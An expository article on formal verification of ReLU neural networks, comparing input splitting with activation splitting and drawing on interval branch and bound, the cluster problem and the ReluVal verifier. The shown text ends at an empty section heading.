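# Input splitting in neural network verification, and when it beats splitting on activations

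## The verification problem and the two ways to divide it

Neural network verification aims to prove that a trained network behaves correctly on every input in a given set. A verifier, the program that attempts the proof, computes guaranteed limits on what the network can output over a region of inputs. If those limits are too loose to settle the question, the verifier can divide the region into smaller ones and try again on each, which is called input splitting. The main alternative is activation splitting, which divides the problem according to whether a chosen neuron inside the network is on or off.

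Both techniques are forms of branch and bound, a general optimization method. In *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020) showed that several earlier verifiers are special cases of this method. They also found input splitting highly effective on small problems with few inputs, but often inadequate on large networks.

### From a property to a single number

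A verification problem consists of a network, a set of inputs and a property that the outputs must have. The set is usually a box, defined by a lower and an upper limit for each input dimension. For an image classifier, the box might contain every image whose pixels each differ from those of a given photograph by at most a small amount, and the property might be that the correct class keeps the highest score.

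It helps to put all properties in the same form. Bunel and colleagues do this by adding layers to the end of the network so that it outputs a single number, which is positive exactly where the property holds. If the property is a linear inequality c·y > b on the outputs y, the number is c·y − b, and one extra linear layer computes it. If several inequalities must hold together, the number is the smallest of the differences c·y − b. If any one of them is enough, it is the largest. Taking a maximum requires no new kind of neuron, because max(x, y) equals ReLU(x − y) + y, as Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020) point out in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*. ReLU is the standard neuron described below.

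This number is the margin. The property holds on the whole box if the smallest margin over the box is positive. If the smallest margin is zero or negative, the input that produces it is a counterexample. Verification is therefore a minimization problem in which only the sign of the minimum matters.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so a method that is fast in every case is unlikely to exist.

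### Stable and unstable neurons

Each layer of a network computes weighted sums of the previous layer's values and passes each sum through an activation function. The most common one in this field is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which turns z into max(z, 0). A ReLU neuron is called active when z is positive, so it outputs z, and inactive when z is negative, so it outputs zero.

If the verifier knew the state of every neuron, and no neuron changed state anywhere in the box, the network would be one linear function on that box. The verifier could then find the minimum simply by setting each input with a positive coefficient to its lower limit and each input with a negative coefficient to its upper limit. But *Learning to Split* (2025) notes that N neurons allow up to 2^N combinations of states, far too many to check one by one.

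Many neurons never change state within a given box. If the computed limits show that a neuron's input is never negative there, or never positive, the neuron is stable and the verifier can treat it as linear. If the limits allow both signs, the neuron is unstable. With crude limits, a neuron can count as unstable even though its true input never crosses zero. Reducing the number of unstable neurons can make verification much faster. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, trained networks to have more stable neurons and cut verification times by a factor of 4 to 13, on top of the gain from making the weights sparse.

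### Interval bounds and the triangle

The simplest way to get limits is interval arithmetic. To find the lowest possible input to a neuron, the verifier multiplies each positive weight by the lower limit of the value it acts on and each negative weight by the upper limit, then adds the products and the bias. Swapping the limits gives the highest possible input. Since ReLU never decreases, the verifier can apply it to both results to get the limits on the neuron's output, then move on to the next layer. Computing limits layer by layer is called bound propagation.

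Bunel and colleagues give an example small enough to work through by hand. The network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which each range from −2 to 2. Its two hidden neurons are a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and b = ReLU(−x₁ − x₂), and its output is y = −a − b. The property to prove is y > −5, so the margin is y + 5. Both neurons receive an input between −4 and 4, so a and b each lie between 0 and 4, and interval arithmetic puts y between −8 and 0. The lower bound on the margin is therefore −3, which is too low to prove the property.

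Yet the property is true. The sum a + b equals the absolute value of x₁ + x₂, which never exceeds 4, so the true smallest margin is 1. The bound's looseness, meaning its gap from the true value, is 4. It arises because the calculation allows a and b to both equal 4, even though at least one of them is always zero.

A better method replaces each unstable neuron with straight lines that enclose it. This is a linear relaxation, and the standard one comes from Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*. For a neuron with input z between l and u, where l < 0 < u, its output h must satisfy

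h ≥ 0,  h ≥ z,  h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

These lines form a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), the smallest convex region that contains the ReLU curve over that range. With z = x₁ + x₂, the third inequality in the example gives a ≤ (z + 4)/2 and b ≤ (−z + 4)/2. Adding these cancels z and leaves a + b ≤ 4. The bound on the margin is now exactly 1, which completes the proof without any splitting.

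Fast bound propagation can fail to prove a property that is true. For example, a single neuron h = ReLU(x), with x between −1 and 1, might have the margin 0.1 + h − x/2. This equals 0.1 + |x|/2, so its true minimum is 0.1. Fast bound propagation typically keeps only one linear lower bound per neuron. *Static Analysis of Neural Networks* (Urban, 2020) gives a common rule for choosing it, which is to use h ≥ 0 if the range of x extends at least as far below zero as above it, and h ≥ x otherwise. Here the rule selects h ≥ 0, which gives a lower bound on the margin of 0.1 − x/2. This bound falls to −0.4 at x = 1, so the method can't prove that the margin is positive.

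The cause is the kink at zero, because no single straight line follows the curve on both sides of it. If x ran only from 0 to 1, h would equal x, and if x ran only from −1 to 0, h would be zero.

Keeping the full triangle would fix this example, because a linear function over a triangle is smallest at a corner, and all three corners lie on the true ReLU curve. That guarantee fails with many neurons, because the triangle also contains points the neuron can never produce, such as h = 0.5 at x = 0, and a solver minimizing the margin can combine these false points across neurons. The triangle's height at z = 0 is −ul/(u − l) and its area is −ul/2, so both shrink to zero as either limit approaches zero. This is why dividing a problem helps. Liu and colleagues explain that a smaller input set leaves less ambiguity about which neurons are active, and so less over-approximation.

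### The branch-and-bound loop

The verifier keeps a list of subproblems, which at first contains only the original problem. It then repeats four steps:

1. Take a subproblem off the list and compute a lower bound on its margin.
2. If the bound is positive, discard the subproblem, since it cannot contain a counterexample.
3. Otherwise run the network on one or more inputs from the subproblem. If the margin at any of them is zero or negative, stop and report a counterexample.
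4. If no counterexample turned up, cut the subproblem into two pieces that together cover it, add both to the list and go back to step 1.

If the list becomes empty, the property is true, because the discarded pieces cover the whole original box. Relaxed bounds alone make a verifier sound, meaning it never reports a false property as true, but they leave it incomplete, so it sometimes returns only "unknown". In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) describe branch and bound as the way current verifiers recover completeness.

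On the two-input example, the loop first bounds the whole box using only interval arithmetic and gets −3. Cutting x₁ at zero gives two halves with a bound of −1 each. Cutting x₂ at zero in both halves gives four quarters with a bound of +1 each, which completes the proof after seven bound computations.

A counterexample is easier to check than a proof, because anyone can test it by running the network once, whereas a proof may rest on thousands of discarded subproblems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that when tools disagree in the field's annual competition, the tool that claims a violation must prove it. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. Because computers round numbers, a counterexample's validity can be uncertain. If it violates the property only when the organizers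 allow an error of 0.0001 in the outputs, it still earns its points, but the organizers do not use it to penalize a tool that reported a proof.

### Cutting the input or cutting the neuron

The loop does not specify how to make the cut in step 4. An input cut splits the box in half along one input dimension and leaves the other dimensions unchanged. The verifier then recomputes its bounds for each smaller box. ReluVal, a verifier from 2018, works this way.

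An activation cut picks an unstable neuron with input z and output h. One subproblem adds z ≥ 0 and sets h = z, and the other adds z ≤ 0 and sets h = 0. The input bounds can stay the same. After at most N successive cuts, every neuron has a known state and the remaining problem is a linear program, which standard solvers handle well. Input cuts have no such limit on depth, since a box can always be halved again.

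With one input, splitting the input and splitting the neuron can produce the same pieces. In the earlier example, h = ReLU(x) on the range from −1 to 1, cutting the input at zero leaves one piece where x ≤ 0 and h = 0, and another where x ≥ 0 and h = x. Splitting the neuron gives the same two pieces. The margin is 0.1 − x/2 on the first and 0.1 + x/2 on the second, so its minimum is 0.1 on both, and the proof that failed before now succeeds. The two splits match only when the input is cut at zero. If x ranged from −1 to 3, halving the range would cut it at 1, and the neuron would remain unstable in the lower half.

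Input cuts and activation cuts differ once a neuron depends on several inputs. In the two-input example, neuron a switches on along the diagonal x₁ + x₂ = 0, while an input cut always runs parallel to a side of the box. The diagonal still crosses two of the four quarters in the proof above. Both neurons are unstable in those quarters, which pass only because they are small. An activation cut on a follows the diagonal. Where x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, neuron b must be zero and the margin is at least 1. The other side is the mirror image, so two pieces are enough instead of four.

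But the verifier has to use the new condition x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 when it bounds b. If it bounds b from the box alone, b can still be anything from 0 to 4, and the bound when a is active stays at −3. Akinwande and colleagues warn that a naive neuron split may not tighten the bounds at all, and that verifiers need extra mechanisms to carry the condition through the network.

### Five inputs and 784 inputs

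Much of the evidence on input splitting comes from one family of networks, ACAS Xu. They are named after a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, which originally chose its advice by looking up scores in a table. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) explain in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that the table took up over 2 gigabytes even after heavy downsampling, too much for certified avionics, so they trained neural networks to approximate it. A single large network saved the space but ran 50 times slower than the table, and an array of 45 small networks removed the delay.

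Katz and colleagues turned a prototype of this system into a verification benchmark. Each network takes five inputs: the distance and angle to the intruding aircraft, its relative heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. It returns five scores, one for "clear of conflict" and one each for a weak or strong turn to the left or right, and the advisory with the lowest score is chosen. There are 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each has 300 ReLU neurons, which *Using Quantifier Elimination to Enhance the Safety Assurance of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes as evenly distributed over six hidden layers, or 50 per layer. The networks in Julian and colleagues' own paper differ slightly, with 45 neurons per layer and the highest-scoring advisory chosen. The benchmark was still in use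 at the 2026 competition.

Its properties can be written directly in the margin form. The first concerns an intruder at least 55,947.691 feet away and moving at no more than 60 feet per second, while the drone flies at 1,145 feet per second or more. The score for "clear of conflict" must then be at most 1,500, so the margin is 1,500 minus that score. The third concerns an intruder dead ahead and closing, when "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. At least one of the other four advisories must score lower, so the margin is the largest of the four differences obtained by subtracting each of their scores from the "clear of conflict" score. The fourth property fixes the intruder's relative heading at zero, so only four of the five inputs vary.

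An ACAS Xu verifier has at most five dimensions to choose from when it splits the input, and up to 300 neurons when it splits on an activation. It rarely has to split on every neuron. Katz and colleagues often found that after splits on about 10% of them, tighter bounds had determined whether the rest were active or inactive.

The handwritten-digit classifiers in *MUC-G4* (2025), a paper on verifying compressed networks, take 784 inputs, one for each pixel, and return ten scores. A robustness property typically lets every pixel vary a little. Halving each input range once splits a five-dimensional ACAS Xu box into 32 smaller boxes, but it would split the digit classifier's box into 2^784, or about 10^236.

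## Interval branch and bound in global optimization

Mathematicians were cutting boxes in half for global optimization long before neural network verification existed. Global optimization means finding the lowest value of a function that may have many local minima. Their method, interval branch and bound, runs almost the same loop as a modern verifier. Its theory predicts how quickly bounds tighten as boxes shrink and where boxes accumulate.

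### Interval arithmetic and the dependency problem

Ramon Moore conceived of interval analysis in 1958, according to the obituary *Ramon E. Moore (1929–2015)*. His 1962 Stanford dissertation, listed in Reliable Computing's *Ramon E. Moore*, was about errors in computer calculations. Because computers round numbers, a program can store a lower and an upper limit instead of one value. It rounds the lower limit down and the upper limit up, so the exact answer always lies between them. The same rules can bound a function over a whole box of inputs, and Hansen (1980), in *Global Optimization Using Interval Analysis*, considered this use more important.

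Each operation on intervals returns every result that the operation could give on numbers inside them:

[a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]
[a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]

The product of two intervals runs from the smallest to the largest of the four products of their endpoints. An increasing function such as ReLU maps an interval to the interval between its values at the two endpoints. A formula's natural interval extension replaces every number with an interval and every operation with its interval version.

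The result always contains the true range, but it can be far too wide. For example, if x is between 0 and 1, then x − x is always zero, but the subtraction rule gives [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1]. This overestimate is called the dependency problem, and it occurs because the rule allows the two occurrences of x to take different values.

How much the dependency problem widens the bounds depends on how the function is written. Scholz (2011), in *Theoretical rate of convergence for interval inclusion functions*, compares two formulas for the same function, 4(x² − x) and (2x − 1)² − 1. Over [0, 2], the first gives [−8, 16] and the second gives the exact range, [−1, 8]. The second formula uses x only once, and a formula that uses each variable once never suffers from the dependency problem. Neural networks rarely have such a formula, since each input usually feeds many neurons. Wang, Pei and colleagues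 (2018), in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, the paper that introduced ReluVal, give a minimal example in which one neuron computes 2x, another computes −x, and the output is their sum. For x in [0, 1], the true range is [0, 1], but interval arithmetic gives [−1, 2].

An inclusion function for f is any rule F that takes a box X and returns an interval containing every value of f on X. The natural interval extension is one example. It is also inclusion isotonic, meaning that if a box Y lies inside X, then F(Y) lies inside F(X). Splitting a box therefore never makes the bounds worse. Wang and colleagues prove isotonicity for interval bounds on ReLU networks by noting that weighted sums and ReLUs both have the property and that chaining operations preserves it.

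Some newer bounds can become looser when the input interval shrinks. This can happen with a common rule, given by Urban, for choosing between the lower lines h ≥ 0 and h ≥ x on h = ReLU(x). On [−4, 3], which extends further below zero than above it, the rule selects h ≥ 0, so the lower bound on h is 0. On the upper half, [−0.5, 3], it selects h ≥ x, and the lower bound drops to −0.5. A verifier can fix this by using the parent interval's bound for each half whenever that bound is tighter.

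### The Moore-Skelboe algorithm

A branch-and-bound method needs only a way to partition a region and a way to compute a lower bound on each piece, as Kearfott (1992) describes. The basic interval version is the Moore-Skelboe algorithm. van Emden and Moa, in *Termination criteria in the Moore-Skelboe Algorithm for Global Optimization by Interval Arithmetic*, set it out roughly as follows:

1. Put the whole box on a list, together with the interval F returns for it.
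2. Take the box whose interval has the lowest lower end.
3. If that interval is narrower than a chosen tolerance, stop. It contains the global minimum.
4. Otherwise cut the box, compute F on the pieces, add them to the list and go back to step 2.

Step 3 is valid because no other box on the list has a lower bound below this one, and the upper end of the interval is above at least one value the function takes.

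In this form the algorithm never discards a box, and van Emden and Moa name the size of the list as its main limitation. Ichida and Fujii added the cutoff test, which keeps track of the lowest function value found so far and discards any box where the function cannot take a lower value. Evaluating the function at the midpoint of each box is a quick way to find low values, so some authors call the cutoff test the midpoint test.

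The function f(x) = x² − 2x + 1.6 has its minimum on [0, 4] at x = 1, where its value is 0.6. On a box [a, b] with a ≥ 0, the lower end of the natural extension is a² − 2b + 1.6. For the whole box this is −6.4, and the value at the midpoint is f(2) = 1.6. The first cut produces the box [0, 2], whose midpoint gives f(1) = 0.6, which is already the minimum.

| Box cut | Lower half | Upper half |
|---|---|---|
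| [0, 4] | [0, 2]: −2.4 | [2, 4]: −2.4 |
| [0, 2] | [0, 1]: −0.4 | [1, 2]: −1.4 |
| [2, 4] | [2, 3]: −0.4 | [3, 4]: 2.6, discarded |
| [1, 2] | [1, 1.5]: −0.4 | [1.5, 2]: −0.15 |
| [0, 1] | [0, 0.5]: 0.6, discarded | [0.5, 1]: −0.15 |
| [2, 3] | [2, 2.5]: 0.6, discarded | [2.5, 3]: 1.85, discarded |
| [1, 1.5] | [1, 1.25]: 0.1 | [1.25, 1.5]: 0.1625 |
| [0.5, 1] | [0.5, 0.75]: 0.35 | [0.75, 1]: 0.1625 |
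| [1.5, 2] | [1.5, 1.75]: 0.35 | [1.75, 2]: 0.6625, discarded |

After 19 bound computations, five boxes remain, and the lowest of their bounds is 0.1. The minimum is now known to lie between 0.1 and 0.6. If f were the margin of a verification problem, the proof would be complete, because every remaining bound is positive. For an optimizer that must find the minimum to three decimal places, most of the work remains.

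### Using slopes to discard boxes

The monotonicity test uses the function's slope. In the example the slope is 2x − 2, which lies between 2 and 6 on [2, 4], so the function rises across that box and is lowest at the left end, x = 2. That point also belongs to the neighboring box [0, 2], so the program can discard [2, 4] without splitting it. If the low end lies on the edge of the original region, the program must keep that end but can drop the rest of the box. With several inputs, the test works one dimension at a time, and if the slope along one input never changes sign, the program can shrink the box to a single face.

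The interval Newton step also uses the slope's own rate of change. At an interior minimum of a smooth function the slope is zero. Let c be the midpoint of a box X, and let F″(X) be an interval containing every value of the second derivative on X. If F″(X) doesn't contain zero, any point of X where the slope vanishes must lie in

N(X) = c − f′(c) / F″(X).

The program keeps only the part of N(X) that lies inside X. If nothing is left, the box has no interior minimum. In the example the second derivative is always 2, so for the whole box N(X) = 2 − 2/2 = 1. One step reduces [0, 4] to a single point, and the program only has to compare f(1) = 0.6 with the values at the two ends, 1.6 and 9.6. Functions whose second derivative varies take several steps, but close to the minimum each step can shrink the box's width to roughly its square. Hansen added Newton steps because cutting and bounding alone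 would converge to the minimum slowly. Newton steps need a smooth function. *An Inclusion Algorithm for Global Optimization in a Portable PASCAL-XSC Implementation* (Ratz, 1992) presents an implementation of Hansen's method that requires a function with two continuous derivatives.

### How fast the bounds tighten

On a box [1, 1 + w], the natural extension of x² − 2x + 1.6 gives a lower bound of 0.6 − 2w, while the true minimum is 0.6. The gap is 2w, so halving the width of the box halves the gap. The gap also halves in the two-input network with the property y > −5 when both sides of the box are halved. It is 4 on the whole box and 2 on a quarter that the diagonal crosses, where the bound is 1 and the true minimum is 3.

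A theorem of Moore's makes this general. Write w(X) for the width of a box's longest side, and suppose the interval F returns is never wider than L·w(X). Cut each side of the box into N equal parts, compute F on every piece and take the union of the results. As Wang and colleagues state it for ReLU networks, the union is wider than the true range by at most

2L·w(X)/N.

The factor of 2 accounts for the union overshooting at both ends. The theorem applies to every ReLU network, because a weighted sum multiplies widths by at most the sum of its absolute weights, and a ReLU never widens an interval. Multiplying together the largest such sum from each layer therefore gives L. In a deep network, that product can be enormous and far larger than the network's true Lipschitz constant, which is the maximum rate at which its output changes. N is the number of parts per side, so a box with d inputs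 breaks into N^d pieces. Scholz considers such methods suitable only for small problems, with up to perhaps six or ten variables.

Bounds differ in how fast their looseness falls. An inclusion function has convergence order α if its interval exceeds the true range by at most K·w(X)^α, for some constant K and all small enough boxes. Natural extensions generally have order 1. Order 2 means that halving a box cuts the looseness to about a quarter, and the usual way to get it is the centred form

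F(X) = f(c) + F′(X)·(X − c),

where c is the midpoint of the box and F′(X) is an interval containing every slope on it. If the slope varies smoothly, its uncertainty shrinks in proportion to the width. The formula multiplies that uncertainty by the distance from the midpoint, which also shrinks in proportion to the width, and the product shrinks with the square. Scholz proves order 2 for continuously differentiable functions whose slopes satisfy a similar condition.

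On the box [1, 1.25] of the example, where the true minimum is 0.6, the centred form gives a lower bound of about 0.553 and the natural extension gives 0.1. On the whole box, the centred form gives −10.4, which is worse than the natural extension's −6.4. This can happen because the order of a bound describes only its behavior on small boxes.

### The cluster problem

If the program has to find the minimum in the example to within 0.001, using only the natural extension and the cutoff test, it ends with 126 boxes that the cutoff test cannot remove. Each is about 0.0005 wide, and all are within about 0.03 of x = 1. Kearfott and Du named this the cluster problem.

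It comes from a race between two quantities. Near a smooth minimum, the function rises with the square of the distance d, roughly as λd²/2, where λ is the curvature. The looseness on a box of width w is at most K·w^α. The cutoff test can fail only where the rise is no greater than the looseness:

λd²/2 ≤ K·w^α, or d ≤ √(2K/λ)·w^(α/2).

Dividing this distance by w gives the number of boxes that can survive on each side of the minimum:

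√(2K/λ)·w^(α/2 − 1).

At order 1, this number grows without limit as the boxes shrink, doubling each time their width shrinks by a factor of four. At order 2, it stays constant. Above order 2, it falls toward zero, leaving only the boxes that touch the minimum.

In *The Cluster Problem in Global Optimization*, Kearfott and Du tested interval branch and bound on (x − 1)², written as x(x − 2) + 1. With the natural extension, the number of leftover intervals doubled each time they divided the tolerance by four, rising from 64 to 512. With the centred form, 6 intervals were left at every tolerance from 0.01 down to 0.0000001.

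With m inputs, the box count is roughly the one-dimensional count raised to the power m. Du and Kearfott, in *The Cluster Problem in Multivariate Global Optimization*, ran a textbook algorithm by Ratschek and Rokne, which always cuts a longest side, on functions of two variables. (Csendes and Ratz (1997), in *Subdivision Direction Selection in Interval Methods for Global Optimization*, found that running time differed substantially between four rules for choosing which side to cut.) On a simple bowl-shaped function, the order-1 bound left 119 boxes at a tolerance of 0.1, then 236, 467, 927 and 1,057 as the tolerance was repeatedly halved. In theory the count should double each time, and it nearly did until the last step. The order-2 bound left between 11 and 14 boxes throughout. On a harder function with 15 critical points in the region, the order-1 counts rose from 105 to 1,140, while the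 order-2 counts stayed between 23 and 35. A monotonicity test can clear most of such a cluster. Near a smooth minimum, the slope grows in proportion to the distance from the minimum, while the uncertainty in the slope's interval shrinks in proportion to the box's width, so only boxes within a fixed number of widths of the minimum can survive. In the one-dimensional example, the test would leave only the two boxes that touch x = 1.

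Even with bounds of order 2, the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, as the mathematician Arnold Neumaier pointed out. *The cluster problem revisited* (Wechsung, Schaber and Barton, 2013) showed that whether it does depends on the constant K. Their analysis places the minimum at the center of a box and uses λ for the smallest curvature in any direction. If K is at most λ/8, one box is enough. If K is at most λ/4, their limit is 1 + 2n boxes for n inputs, and once K exceeds 9λ/4, the limit is exponential in n. Two bounds of the same order can therefore perform very differently. The position of the minimum also matters, because a minimum at a corner can belong to up to 2^n boxes.

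This analysis assumes that the function flattens out at its minimum. If the function instead rises linearly from the minimum with slope s, the cutoff test fails only where s·d ≤ K·w^α. At order 1, that leaves about K/s boxes on each side, however small the boxes are. Kearfott and Du observed this with the same function on [1.01, 5], where the minimum is at the left endpoint and the slope there is 0.02. With K close to 1, the formula gives about 50 boxes, and the count leveled off at 51. Kannan and Barton (2017), in *The cluster problem in constrained global optimization*, also note that order-1 bounds may suffice when the minimum is at a kink.

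### What changes for a verifier

A verifier only has to determine the sign of the minimum, so it compares each lower bound with zero instead of with the best value found so far. Finding a low point therefore doesn't help unless that point is a counterexample. Always splitting the box with the lowest bound first also matters less. If the property is true, the verifier must split every box whose bound isn't positive, and the order doesn't change the total number of splits. If the property is false, the verifier can find a counterexample sooner with a good order.

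The closer the true minimum is to zero, the more finely the verifier has to split the input. Suppose the minimum is μ > 0 and the looseness on a box of width w is at most K·w. Then every box narrower than μ/K passes, so the loop must end. In the worked example, μ is 0.6 and K is 2, so boxes narrower than 0.3 pass, and the proof finished at a width of 0.25. If the minimum is exactly zero, the loop may never end.

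For a smooth function, a small μ brings back the cluster problem if the verifier uses only order-1 bounds, without a monotonicity test. Wechsung and colleagues find that the number of boxes grows as (1/ε)^(n/2) as an optimizer's tolerance ε shrinks, and μ takes the place of ε here. ReLU networks partly avoid this because they are piecewise linear, so the margin has no rounded bottom. It reaches its minimum at a kink or on the edge of the box, and typically rises linearly from there. That leaves about K/s boxes on each side in each dimension, which can still be many if the slope is shallow.

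A sharp kink at the minimum does not prevent boxes from clustering when the function reaches that minimum along a whole line. Let z = x₁ + x₂ and take the margin 0.1 + ReLU(z) − z/2, which equals 0.1 + |z|/2. It reaches its minimum of 0.1 everywhere on the diagonal z = 0. Boxes of width w cluster along this line, and their number is proportional to 1/w.

Kinks also rule out the fastest tools of global optimization. The second derivative of a ReLU network is zero on each linear piece and doesn't exist at a kink, so a Newton step can't divide by it. The centred form still gives valid bounds, but it loses its second-order convergence. For a margin of 0.1 + ReLU(x) − x/2 on a box of width w centred on zero, the slope is −1/2 on one side and 1/2 on the other, however narrow the box. The centred form gives a lower bound of 0.1 − w/4, while the true minimum is 0.1, so the error shrinks only in proportion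 to w. Once the box lies entirely on one side of the kink, the slope is constant and the bound is exact.

The monotonicity test also works on neural networks, because it needs only limits on the slope. A ReLU has slope 1 when it is active and 0 when it is inactive, and a verifier can use the interval [0, 1] for an unstable one. Multiplying these slopes and the weights backward through the layers gives limits on how the margin changes with each input. If the limits for an input have the same sign, Wang and colleagues replace that input's range with its two end values, so they never need to cut it. In the two-input network with the margin y + 5, this works on the quarter where both inputs run from 0 to 2. The margin there falls as either input increases, so its minimum is 1, at the corner (2, 2). On the quarters that the diagonal crosses, both neurons are unstable and the limits on each slope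 are −1 and 1, so the test cannot help.

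## ReluVal: bisection with symbolic intervals

ReluVal, which Wang and colleagues released in 2018, applies interval branch and bound to ReLU networks. Earlier verifiers such as Reluplex relied on SMT solvers, general-purpose programs that decide whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can all hold at once, but ReluVal needs no solver. Its main addition to interval branch and bound is a tighter inclusion function, the symbolic interval.

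### Carrying expressions instead of numbers

Wang and colleagues illustrate the idea with a toy collision-avoidance network. Its inputs are the distance x to an intruder, which ranges from 4 to 6, and the intruder's angle of approach y, which ranges from 1 to 5. One hidden neuron computes 2x + 3y and another computes x + y. The output is a steering angle, ReLU(2x + 3y) − ReLU(x + y), and the property to verify is that this angle is at most 20.

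Plain interval arithmetic gives [0, 22] for the output, so the proof fails. An output of 22 is impossible, because 2x + 3y reaches 27 only at x = 6 and y = 5, while x + y falls to 5 only at x = 4 and y = 1. Cutting the box reduces this error:

| Box | 2x + 3y | x + y | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole box | [11, 27] | [5, 11] | [0, 22] |
| y from 1 to 3 | [11, 21] | [5, 9] | [2, 16] |
| y from 3 to 5 | [17, 27] | [7, 11] | [6, 20] |
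| x from 4 to 5 | [11, 25] | [5, 10] | [1, 20] |
| x from 5 to 6 | [13, 27] | [6, 11] | [2, 21] |

Cutting y gives an overall range of [2, 20], which completes the proof only because the property allows an output of exactly 20. Cutting x leaves an upper limit of 21, so the verifier would have to cut again.

A symbolic interval avoids the cut. Each neuron carries two linear expressions in the inputs, a lower and an upper bound on its value, instead of two numbers. Both hidden neurons in the example are positive throughout the box, so their ReLUs leave the expressions 2x + 3y and x + y unchanged. The output becomes (2x + 3y) − (x + y) = x + 2y. ReluVal substitutes the limits on x and y only at this point, which gives the exact range, [6, 16].

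In the first layer, a neuron's lower and upper expressions are both its weighted sum of the inputs. In later layers, ReluVal combines the previous layer's expressions as interval arithmetic combines bounds, swapping the lower and upper expressions wherever a weight is negative.

ReluVal can easily find the extremes of an expression over a box by evaluating it at the center, then adding or subtracting the sum of each coefficient's absolute value times half the box's width in that dimension. For x + 2y, the center value is 11 and the adjustment is 1·1 + 2·2 = 5, which again gives 6 and 16. Symbolic intervals need more memory and arithmetic than plain intervals. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs, so each expression has five coefficients and a constant. Each neuron has two expressions and therefore needs 12 numbers, where plain interval arithmetic needs two.

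### Giving up the expression at an unstable neuron

A ReLU isn't linear across zero, so ReluVal can't always keep both expressions. Liu and colleagues set out its rule in three cases:

- If the upper expression is never positive on the box, the neuron is inactive and both expressions become 0.
- If the lower expression is never negative on the box, the neuron is active and both expressions stay as they are.
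- Otherwise the neuron is unstable and the lower expression becomes 0. The upper expression survives if it is never negative on the box. If it can be negative, ReluVal replaces it with a constant, its largest value on the box.

The constant is necessary because a ReLU's output is never negative, so an expression that can fall below zero is not a valid upper bound on it. In the first layer the two expressions are identical, so every unstable neuron there loses both. Later layers then treat its output as an independent quantity between zero and the constant, and the dependency problem returns.

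Symbolic intervals therefore help most where neurons are stable. They do not help on the earlier two-input network, with a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), b = ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) and the margin 5 − a − b. Both neurons are unstable on the whole box, so ReluVal bounds each by the constants 0 and 4 and gets a lower bound of −3 on the margin, the same as plain interval arithmetic. It then needs the same cuts into four quarters. Bisection helps ReluVal partly because smaller boxes have fewer unstable neurons, which lets it keep more symbolic expressions.

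Wang and colleagues prove that the symbolic interval always contains the true output range and always lies inside the plain one. They also write that their proofs, including the one for inclusion isotonicity, work for symbolic intervals, but isotonicity doesn't carry over. Let x run from −1 to 1, let p = ReLU(x) and q = ReLU(p + 2x + 1.5), and let the output be q − 2x. (A neuron that always stays active can pass x on to the later layers.) On the whole range, p lies between 0 and 1, so the upper expression for q is 2x + 2.5. ReluVal keeps this expression because it is never negative. The 2x then cancels, and the upper limit on the output is 2.5. On the lower half, from −1 to 0, p is exactly zero and the upper expression for q is 2x + 1.5. This can be negative, so ReluVal replaces it with 1.5, and the limit on the output rises to 3.5 even though p is now known exactly. Both limits are correct,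 so verification remains sound, and keeping the parent's limit again solves the problem.

### The refinement loop

ReluVal follows the usual branch-and-bound loop. It computes bounds with symbolic intervals and tests only the box's midpoint for a counterexample. Before each split, it uses a backward pass to bound the output's slope with respect to each input, then halves the box along the dimension where the slope bounds and the box's width allow the output to change most. The boxes form a binary tree, which Wang and colleagues call a bisection tree. ReluVal stops without an answer if it reaches a preset number of iterations.

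Testing only the midpoint of each box can easily miss a counterexample, but every cut adds two new midpoints, and these are concentrated where the bounds remain inconclusive. Wang and colleagues compared ReluVal with the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for a violation by following the network's gradient from a starting input. On 40 ACAS Xu cases that contain violations, ReluVal found one every time. The attack found one in 24 cases when given 50 starting inputs and in 6 when given 10.

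ReluVal also uses the slope limits to test for monotonicity. If the output only rises or only falls as an input increases, ReluVal replaces that input's range with its two ends. In the toy network, the slopes are 1 in x and 2 in y everywhere, so only the four corners need checking, where the output is 6, 8, 14 and 16. Replacing a range produces at most two boxes, the same as a single cut.

This step is sound only if the margin itself is monotone. Wang and colleagues argue that if the slope of each output never changes sign, no value in the middle can violate the property unless one of the ends does. That holds for a single inequality on one output, but it can fail for a property that needs only one of several inequalities to hold, such as the ACAS Xu rule that "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. Suppose that x runs from 0 to 1 and that either x − 0.7 or 0.3 − x must be positive.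 Both are monotone, and at each end one of them equals 0.3, but at x = 0.5 both are −0.2. The margin is the larger of the two differences, which falls and then rises, so a test on the margin's own slope would correctly keep the middle.

ReluVal can check many boxes at once because no box's result depends on another's. Wang and colleagues found that simply dividing up the work left most processors idle, because bisection trees are lopsided and a few threads kept refining long after the others had finished. They couldn't predict which branches would run deep, and starting a thread for every box would have added too much scheduling overhead. Their program instead identifies branches that may be deep while it runs and redistributes them among the idle threads.

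Rounding can also make a proof wrong, because the computed interval may no longer contain the true values. Wang and colleagues give the example of a neuron whose output lies between 0.00000001 and 0.00000002. A computer that keeps seven decimal places stores this as [0, 0], and multiplying by a weight of 1,000 still gives [0, 0] instead of [0.00001, 0.00002]. ReluVal avoids this by using interval arithmetic with outward rounding, which rounds lower limits down and upper limits up. It uses 32-bit numbers, which proved precise enough for ACAS Xu. Wang and colleagues report that Reluplex returned false counterexamples because of rounding, and they left two networks out of one comparison for that reason.

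### What each part contributes

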